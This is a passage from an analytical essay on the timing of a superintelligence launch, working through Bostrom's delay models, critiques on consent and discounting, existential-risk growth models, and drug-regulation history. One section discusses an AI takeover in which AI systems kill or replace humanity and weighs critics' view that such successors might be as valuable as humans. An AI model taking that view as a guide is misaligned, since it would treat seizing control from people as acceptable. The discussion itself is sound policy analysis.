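Bostrom's calculation also leaves out some outcomes, such as a permanent AI-backed dictatorship that makes life worse than death. He gives life after a successful launch a positive value, and the only failure he considers is death. On the other hand, he notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building such an AI could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

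### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the developer choose a launch date. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe is *p*₀ if the developer launches today, and safety work reduces it at a rate *r*, so that a launch after *t* years has a risk of *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). If the developer launches at time *t*, the average person can expect to live for

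(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part multiplies the share of people who are still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. This total is greatest when the delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the formula gives a negative number, the developer should launch immediately.

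Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best delay is about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases the developer launches when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%.

Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk for a group of 100 people. If the developer waits another year, 2.5 of them die, 2 of whom would have survived a launch today. Safety work that year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves about 2 of the others, so the gain and the loss almost cancel. At a risk of 50%, waiting another year loses only 1.25 people who would have survived the launch and saves about 5, so the developer should wait. At 5%, it loses 2.4 and saves 0.5.

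Waiting another year does exactly as much harm as good when the risk is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is 18.6% here. The starting risk does not appear in this expression because each year's choice depends only on the future harms and benefits of waiting another year. A higher starting risk just takes longer to fall to the threshold.

In the model, about 21% of the people alive today die during the 9.4-year delay. But the delay raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to about 64%.

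The threshold changes a great deal with the speed of safety work:

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work is very slow, people die during the wait and the system becomes hardly any safer. If it is very fast, the system is soon safe and a long delay is unnecessary. The longest delays come when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. These results, like Gan's, therefore depend on a rate that nobody has measured.

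### Too many deaths in the first years

The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is much higher than the figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. That figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, whereas a rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million.

The difference arises because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk, which makes a child of ten and a woman of ninety equally likely to die next year. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average number of remaining years. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die soon, and most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years.

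At a death rate of 0.8% a year, fewer than one of the 100 people dies in another year of waiting, while a year of safety work at a launch risk of 20% still saves about 2. The same formula puts the threshold risk at about 6%. A system that starts at 20% risk takes about 11 years to reach that threshold, rather than 8 months. This overstates the wait somewhat, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, deaths alone justify much less hurry over the next decade than Bostrom's basic model implies.

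### Impatience and better lives

In one further version of the model, Bostrom discounts the future, so that people value a year less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years valued in full, and 40 expected years about as much as 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the tolerable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

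We can also assume that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. If a year then is worth two years now, people have more to gain from a launch and less reason to wait.

A third change accounts for the possibility that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. Bostrom makes the value of *x* years of life proportional to *x*^0.74, using an exponent from the middle of the range health economists have estimated. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes their future about 1.67 times as valuable, rather than twice.

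The table adds these changes one after another, with safety work removing 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| And life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
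| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting can favour waiting, because it makes life in distant centuries count for less, or speed, because it makes people impatient for a better life. If life after the launch is longer but no better, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which people should launch from 18.6% to 15.1%. If life is both longer and twice as good, the same rate raises that risk from 18.9% to 24.7%.

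However, the promise of a better life has a limited effect. With a 3% discount rate and the same speed of safety work, the launch threshold never exceeds about 34%, even if life afterwards is thousands of times better. A failed launch forfeits that life just as an early death does, so the better that life would be, the more reason there is to make the launch safer.

These changes also make the overstated death rate matter less. If people discount the future at 3% and expect life to be twice as good, cutting the yearly death rate to 0.8% lowers the launch threshold from about 25% to about 16%, a smaller drop than in the basic model. The remaining reason to hurry is mostly impatience. Having to wait is a different kind of loss from dying, because people who survive the delay still get the better life, only later.

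### Whose deaths count for more?

The best launch date for each person depends on their own death rate. If we replace the average death rate in the basic model with a patient's yearly rate of 10%, the launch threshold rises from 18.6% to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In the basic model, that person loses nothing by waiting another year and should want safety work to continue until age has made waiting more dangerous.

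Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. He argues that if benefits to people who are badly off get extra weight, as prioritarianism holds they should, the best launch date is earlier than in his other models, though he does not calculate by how much.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich ones, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their younger age. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

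The argument also depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old have the strongest claim, which favours speed, but if it is having lived few years, the young do, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second view using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a better claim to the drug.

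He takes more seriously the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. On this "full cup" view, dying at 30 is a great misfortune, but living to 700 is not much better than living to 70. The best launch date would then be considerably later, because a successful launch would add little to the lives of old people, while a failed one would deprive young people of a full life.

Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence about whether the seventh century of a life would be worth as much as the first, which we would have to judge in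 order to value a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

### Growth, long lives and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a related trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth, with the aim of maximising total welfare. The AI carries a constant risk of extinction for each year it runs. This is a state risk, unlike the step risk of a launch in Bostrom's models. Jones's planner therefore decides when to stop running the AI, rather than when to launch it.

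Jones finds that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner should tolerate much more total risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

An invented example shows why lower death rates matter so much. Suppose unlimited wealth would make each year of life at most 1.25 times as good as it is now. Someone with 40 years left should then accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death to become rich, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the AI also gave them 80 years instead of 40, success would be worth 2.5 times their present life, and they should accept a risk of up to 60%. Additional money is worth less the more people have, but in this example the additional years are worth as much as the first ones.

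The same reasoning can support caution. In earlier work that Bostrom cites, Jones and Robert Hall argued that as societies grow richer, they should spend a larger share of their income on prolonging life, because consuming more adds little to their wellbeing. Jones later argued that it can even be best to restrain growth for the sake of safety. People who expect advanced AI mainly to make them richer therefore have much less reason to accept a risk of extinction than people who expect it to cure ageing.

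### Would people accept the gamble?

Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, agrees that a safe superintelligence would have an excellent chance of radically extending life. He objects to how Bostrom derives a recommended date from that premise.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a developer who launches a superintelligence makes that decision for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for such a momentous step.

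When critics made a similar point in the discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that a patient usually makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. Likewise, he argued, we can work out how a launch date would affect people's interests without settling who should choose it. His reply justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a developer relying on it to launch without asking anyone.

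A supporter of speed could add that nobody asks the people who die during a moratorium for their consent either. Sunstein's point about baselines applies here, since requiring consent to the launch but not to the delay treats the present death rate as natural. A popular vote might still be the best way to decide, but it would have to present voters with both risks.

Häggström also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He expects that an ordinary person would say they would accept less than a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He thinks overriding such preferences for people's own good would be extreme paternalism.

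He offers no survey to support this guess, but one can test Bostrom's own numbers. Bostrom writes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. His model rules out that bet because it gives extra years diminishing value, but it still implies that someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 40% risk of death to get 80. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to think the model understates how much people dislike gambling with their lives, and a stronger dislike would make the best delay longer.

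Other critics in the discussion of Bostrom's paper note that, besides long and pleasant lives, people now alive want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concern for grandchildren favours a later date while concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. The wish for humanity to continue is not offset in this way.

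The strength of those wishes is harder to judge. One participant cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the most direct way do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. He also points to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. Another replies that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still be far from indifferent to extinction. If so, extinction is worse for people now alive than the loss of their own remaining years, and Bostrom's models leave out that additional harm.

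Häggström's final objection is that Bostrom openly leaves future generations out of the analysis, which gives him what Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out the consequences of one moral view. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, especially when the leaders of AI companies may read it.

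Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody can simply pick a launch date, and attempts to change it may have other effects. In the discussion, he adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, but says it may be part of a more plausible view. On this reading, the dates he calculates are not recommendations, but deaths during a delay are still a real loss to be weighed.

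### A few survivors

A different objection starts from Bostrom's note that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97% of people die. A launch that was sure to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. It would pass the test in the first model, although most people would regard it as an atrocity.

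The same objection applies to the later models. Launching at an 18.6% risk of killing everyone causes as many deaths on average as a launch that is sure to kill about 1.5 billion people. The first launch may even be worse for someone who cares at all about what happens after their own death, because the second leaves survivors who can carry on.

A defender of the model can reply that the two cases differ morally even if the average outcome is the same. In the certain case, some people are sacrificed so that others can live for centuries, while in the gamble everyone faces the same risk and shares the same fate. Someone who objects to unequal outcomes can therefore consistently prefer the gamble. One could also distinguish deliberate killing from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, though that distinction is less convincing for a developer who expects an 18.6% chance of extinction and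 launches anyway.

The reply about equality also fails if a successful launch benefits people unequally. Suppose only one person in ten gets the life-extending treatment and the rest live for 40 more years, as they would have anyway. The average life after a successful launch is then 176 years. By that average, launching still beats never launching at any risk below 77%, even though it would be against the interests of the nine people in ten who would risk their lives for no benefit.

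### Would the cures follow, and would they need superintelligence?

All of these results assume that a successful launch almost ends death from disease and ageing. Häggström grants this, but others may not. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the launch threshold in the basic model would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. If safety work also removed 10% of the risk each year, the developer should wait almost 11 years when the starting risk is 20% and over 19 years when it is 50%.

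A slow start to the medical gains would matter less. Suppose clinical trials and manufacturing enough for the whole world take ten years. A one-year delay then causes no extra deaths at first, but the treatments still reach everyone a year later, and people they would have saved in that year die. The launch threshold hardly changes, so the time between a discovery and its use barely supports the claim that delay does little harm.

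A stronger reason for waiting would be that people can get the cures in some other way. Bostrom discusses how effective treatments for ageing might come from ordinary research, less advanced AI, or narrow medical uses of a powerful system that its developer has not fully launched. If we became confident that death rates from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since the risk of dying during those 50 years would be about the same as in fewer than ten years at today's death rates.

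Bostrom doesn't expect this to happen soon. He thinks systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, partly because clinical trials take time. If these systems do change the death rate much, he thinks they are more likely to raise it, through new weapons or war. But he doesn't estimate the chance of a medical breakthrough during the several decades that most people alive today have left, even though he says a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably.

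The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is therefore an upper limit on how many deaths each day of delay would cause. Some of those deaths would happen even with a superintelligence, and over a long delay other research would prevent some of the rest. A moratorium that stopped all AI research on new medicines would also lead to more deaths than one that stopped only the development of more general systems and let medical researchers keep using the AI they already had.

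## How much does delay cost if future generations count?

Bostrom's timing models leave out people not yet alive. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, the permanent losses from delay are far larger in absolute terms but matter much less to the decision.

### Permanent and still small

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later. Stars are already burning, and nobody can recover the energy that goes unused. He considers only our supercluster of galaxies, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that, with advanced technology, each star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and a century of delay would forfeit about 10³⁸ potential lives.

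Readers who doubt that simulated people would count can use his lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. On that estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would use up very little of the time available. If a settled future lasted a billion years and every year were equally valuable, ten million years would hold 1% of its value. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a five-year delay forfeits 5 × 10³⁶ potential lives on the higher estimate, but it is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about one in 200 million.

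The expansion of the universe causes a second permanent loss. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that eventually nothing sent from Earth, even light, will reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that people could still affect about 20 billion galaxies and that about three of them become unreachable each year, or roughly one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

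Ord argues that the relative loss is usually what matters. If a year of extra care improved humanity's chance of ever setting out into space by one part in five billion, the year would be worthwhile. In *The Precipice* (2020), he rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for the same reason. His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which is the most widely accepted view in cosmology but not a settled one.

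No later effort can recover a galaxy that has slipped out of reach, so its loss completely fails the third test of correction. On the impersonal view, the second premise of the correctability reply is still true because the loss is a tiny share of the total. The deaths of the roughly 310 million people who would die during a five-year delay also count on this view, but the total is so large that they hardly affect the result, which many people find hard to accept.

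### What the ten million years depend on

Bostrom's conclusion holds on any view that adds up what is good in people's lives and gives each life the same weight, however many others there are and whenever it is lived. It therefore doesn't require strict utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. Bostrom says that even some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion.

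The discount rate would have to be very low, however. At a constant 3% a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only about four months of delay, rather than ten million years. Extinction counted for so little in the pollution models for the same reason.

The conclusion also depends on humanity lasting a long time after a successful launch. In *Summary*, Harris describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so if the risk is severe. Thorstad finds that the case for reducing it is stronger when the risk is lower. If every century after the launch carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years, and a five-year delay would take away about 0.5% of that future. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the launch risk by something like half a percentage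 point, which is much more than one in 200 million.

Someone who thinks a delay could reduce the launch risk from 20% to 15% can accept Thorstad's argument and still favour the delay. If they expect a much smaller reduction, their case for delay depends on the value of the very long future.

### The danger of waiting

The losses from delay discussed so far are unused stars, unreachable galaxies and deaths that leave humanity intact. Humanity could also go extinct while it waits, in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence might have prevented. On the impersonal view, this state risk is much worse than the other losses because it threatens the whole future.

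Suppose that before the launch there is a chance *h* each year of an existential catastrophe from some other cause, and that a successful launch ends this danger. As in Bostrom's timing model, the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at the rate *r*. If people launch after *t* years, the chance that humanity gets through both dangers is

*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)).

The best launch date maximizes the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch.

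To find that date, consider waiting a little longer when the remaining launch risk is *p*. The chance of a background catastrophe is *h* a year, but it destroys a good future only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *h*(1 − *p*) a year. Meanwhile, safety work removes *rp* a year from the launch risk. The loss and the gain are equal when

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

If the launch risk starts above this threshold, the best delay is

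*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*].

The table reuses the earlier starting risk of 20% and yearly reduction of 10% (*r* is about 0.105). Launching immediately would give humanity an 80% chance of survival.

| Background risk a year | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
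| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |
| 3% | 22% | None | 80% |

Bostrom's person-affecting model has the same form but uses ordinary deaths in place of background extinction risk. For the same starting risk and rate of safety work, it recommends a delay of only about 8 months, so the best date depends heavily on whether future generations count. If they do count, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year shortens the best delay by 21 years.

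The first row uses an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes this bound from earlier research. If natural causes were the only dangers besides AI, there would be almost no reason to hurry. Any strong argument for speed on the impersonal view therefore has to rest on dangers that humans create, for which there is no comparable historical record.

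Slow safety work also weakens the case for waiting. If it removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice would be to wait about 79 years if the background risk were 0.1% a year, but to launch immediately, at 20% risk, if it were 1%. If nothing could ever make the launch safer, even a launch with a 90% chance of catastrophe would beat waiting forever, because a constant background danger would eventually kill everyone. That result assumes that nobody ever finds another way to reduce the background danger.

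The background danger may also change during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that other risky technologies may arrive in that time, including synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons. A safe superintelligence that came first could help people through those transitions, but if superintelligence came last, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

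Suppose two such technologies would arrive during a long delay, each with a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving until the AI launch. To improve humanity's chances, the delay would have to reduce the launch risk from 20% to below about 11%. This assumes that the other technologies arrive on schedule while AI is on hold. The delay would be safer if work on them also slowed because AI was less capable, or if governments delayed the most dangerous ones too.

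The calculation is also based on what is best for humanity, but a government may care more about its own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. It would launch after about 8 years, at a launch risk of 8.7%, although humanity should wait 29 years, when the risk would be 0.9%. Launching that early would give humanity a 91% chance of surviving both dangers, compared with 96% for the longer wait.

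Better safety research might not close this gap. If a new technique halved the launch risk early in the wait, the government would reach its threshold about six and a half years sooner and still launch at the same 8.7% risk.

### Does faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. In their first model, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. People pass through each level once, and faster progress shortens their time at each dangerous level.

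Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61%. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance rises to about 78%. Stopping partway through would be worst, because humanity would face the yearly risk indefinitely.

The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one reason to hope that it will: people spend more on safety as they grow richer. A risky new technology is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one, which has less use for additional consumption and more to lose. The danger can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Aschenbrenner's original paper described the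 present as a possible "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay much for protection.

In the main example, humanity starts with about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and the current danger is 0.1% a year. A ten-year leap forward in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. A ten-year pause in technological progress, with the danger unchanged, would lower it by about the same amount.

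Ten years of delay would put only about two billionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. On these figures, the danger added by the delay matters over three million times as much, but it is still small compared with what supporters of a pause hope to gain. A ten-year standstill would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a later AI launch from 20% to just below 19.2%.

### When faster progress is itself the danger

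A launch carries a step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Speed has no clear advantage for this kind of risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when people introduce it, faster progress brings the risks forward without changing their total. Doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger each year but halves the number of years in which people face it.

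Faster development raises the total danger people face in reaching a given level of technology if the yearly danger grows by a larger factor than the speed. If doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because testers have to skip checks, the total doubles. If doubling the speed adds only 40% to the yearly danger, the total falls by about 30%.

Good policy can make speed safer than this suggests. In one version of the model, a government responds to greater danger by giving up more consumption for safety. With some plausible settings, a brief acceleration then lowers the total risk, even if doubling the speed would make each year six times as dangerous without the government's response. But the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many risky experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new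 diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. They say their model exaggerates the effect.

When only transitions are dangerous, stopping completely is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), a newer version of the paper, adds that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage from that version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, very fast growth can still be worse than moderate growth when danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

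These results concern speeding up all technology together. A pause in AI would slow one technology while work on vaccines, disease monitoring and AI safety continued. An example in the 2024 paper shows how much this matters. In it, danger rises with technology, while safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly, with the level after *t* years equal to (1 + *t*)^0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, it outpaces the safety measures and catastrophe becomes certain. People who want to pause AI believe that something similar is happening now.

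Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic results also assume that governments respond well to danger. The two accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn these results, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

Participants in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, doubted that wealth would have this effect. One argued that states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear may persist however rich they become. Another noted that the draft's graphs cover centuries, while people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years. Over the first century, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. If the AI transition comes within that period, humanity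 has to survive it before benefiting from any safety that greater wealth might bring.

### Would delay also postpone the end?

The usual case for progress is that it makes every later generation better off. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) that this case is incomplete, because humanity will end one day and the value of faster progress depends on what causes that end.

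Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of life is 1 in the first period and rises by 1 each period, and that humanity lasts for five periods. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Now suppose all progress happens one period earlier or later.

| Progress | Total if the end date is fixed | Total if progress brings the end |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 15 | 15 |
| One period ahead | 20 | 14 |
| One period behind | 10 + 1 = 11 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

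If an asteroid or the death of the sun ends humanity on a fixed date, faster progress removes a poor period early on and adds a rich one at the end. But if humanity ends because it discovers a fatal technology, faster progress also brings that discovery forward, so humanity loses the poor period without gaining a rich one. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

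If superintelligence were certain to destroy humanity whenever people built it, a year's delay would give everyone another year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, speed doesn't change the chance of survival when catastrophe is certain, but it can still affect how long people have before the catastrophe.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he denies that he is arguing against progress. He thinks economists who claim progress is valuable need to address the question, which they have mostly hidden by assuming that progress continues forever. He also doubts that protection from natural disasters is enough to justify speeding up progress in general, because the natural risk of extinction is low and progress seems to be creating larger risks.

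On the impersonal view, gaining or losing one year matters very little in itself. A delay could be worth millions of years if it prevents the end of humanity, but only about one year if it postpones the end by a year. The case for waiting therefore still depends mainly on whether people can use the time to make the launch safer.

### What if AI systems carried on?

These calculations all treat an AI catastrophe as the loss of the whole future. Some people who want to maximise total wellbeing think this may be wrong. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might go on to settle the galaxies, and their lives might be as valuable as human ones. These critics agree that this would be a disaster for the people who died, but they suspect that the usual argument for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which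 Bostrom's argument about total wellbeing cannot justify.

The objection affects how much people should give up to avoid an AI takeover. Let *v* be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of a successful launch. A takeover then destroys only 1 − *v* of the future, while a nuclear war or pandemic still destroys all of it. The threshold for launching rises to

*p* = *h*/[(1 − *v*)(*h* + *r*)].

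With a 20% starting risk, a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety work at the same rate as before, the best delay is 29 years if the AI successors' future would be worthless. It falls to about 22 years if their future would be half as good as a human one, and to about 7 years if it would be 90% as good. If it would be more than about 95% as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. A moderate chance that AI successors would live well shortens the best delay, but the objection defeats the impersonal case for delay only if we expect their future to be nearly as good as ours, or better.

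One reply is that AI systems might have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no wellbeing. The critics answer that many people who worry about AI risk accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of. On that theory, advanced AI systems could well be conscious. But functionalism doesn't imply that every capable system is conscious, since two systems can behave similarly and process information differently.

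Another reply is that the successors might have experiences but care about the wrong things. They could spend a galaxy's resources on a goal that gives nobody a good life, or create minds that suffer. The critics ask whose standards make a goal wrong. People also disagree about values, and arguing that only human values count may be no better than arguing that only North American values do.

That answer works against someone who objects only that AI systems would be different from us. It works less well against someone who asks whether the systems would live good lives or help others do so, because a utilitarian has to care about that with any species.

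An AI civilisation and a human one may not be equally good on average, even if nobody knows which would contain more value. The critics treat this uncertainty as a reason to suspend judgement instead of assuming the worst. But valuable lives may require several things at once, including consciousness, mostly good experiences and some concern for others, and a very capable system could lack any of them. A takeover would also be some evidence about the successors' character, since systems that had killed billions of people to get their way would be less likely to care about others' wellbeing. How strong this evidence is depends on why they did it. Human history also gives reasons to doubt that people would use the galaxies well.

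Someone who is happy for AI systems to inherit the future could still favour a delay, to learn which systems are conscious and how to build ones that cooperate and flourish. The critics doubt that developers would use the time for this. They fear that work on controlling AI might entrench human prejudices instead, and they point out that people alive now would miss years of medical progress. If AI successors were as valuable as humans, those missed years would matter much more to the decision, because preventing an AI takeover would not make the future more valuable.

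## Can excessive caution go unnoticed or become permanent?

Almost every estimate of the losses from delay so far has assumed that the delay ends. The third premise of the correctability reply, that people can notice an error of excessive caution and then stop it, gives a reason to expect that it will. But people may never find out that a five-year wait was a mistake, or they may find out and be unable to end the wait.

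### The patients nobody can name

Suppose a regulator approves a heart drug that kills 100 people. Doctors report the deaths, families sue, and politicians ask who signed the approval. Suppose instead that the regulator delays a good heart drug for two years, and 1,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Doctors record the cause of death as heart failure. Other patients would have died even with the drug, so nobody can tell which patients it would have saved. The 1,000 deaths appear only as the difference between the death rates with and without the drug, and nobody can observe the rate with the drug until doctors start using it.

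A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay. Sunstein attributed this kind of bias to people overlooking the deaths a precaution causes. The incentive affects even an official who sees those deaths clearly, because only deaths caused by haste are likely to end a career. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the agency for approving drugs, but that he could not find one about its failure to approve a drug.

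The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962 Congress had begun requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It acted after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Caution had worked in that case, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

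Peltzman used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and he attributed the shortfall to the law. He then compared what patients lost by having fewer new drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that, on balance, the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

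Critics replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same requirement. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened anyway, the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar in the United States, and the rest of the decline had other causes.

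A more serious objection is that a count of new drugs includes the useless ones. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed drugs it had approved under the old rules. By 1984 it had assessed about 3,400 products and judged about 1,050 ineffective. Peltzman thought doctors would soon have discovered which drugs didn't work and stopped prescribing them. But patients recover or die for many reasons, and a doctor who treats a few dozen of them may never find out whether a drug helped. Controlled trials can show this, so the wait that Peltzman counted as a loss also produced knowledge that ordinary use might not have.

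The bias does not make every decision too cautious. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best figure was between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax. The fact that some victims go unseen is a reason to suspect excessive caution, but confirming it requires a calculation for each case.

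### When people do notice

People harmed by delay can sometimes draw attention to it. In October 1988, people with AIDS and their supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were ill, knew which drugs were in trials, and had organized. The agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

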